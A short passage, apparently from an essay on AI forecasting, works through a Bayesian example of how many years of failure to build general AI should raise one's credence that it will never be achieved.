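Years without success would gradually support Larson. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that people will never find the missing idea, and otherwise expects a 3% chance of success each year. After 50 years of failure, she should raise the 20% to about 53%. After ten years, she should raise it only to about 25%, so even from a long bust that ended without general cognitive capability, she would learn very little about whether AI will ever reach it.
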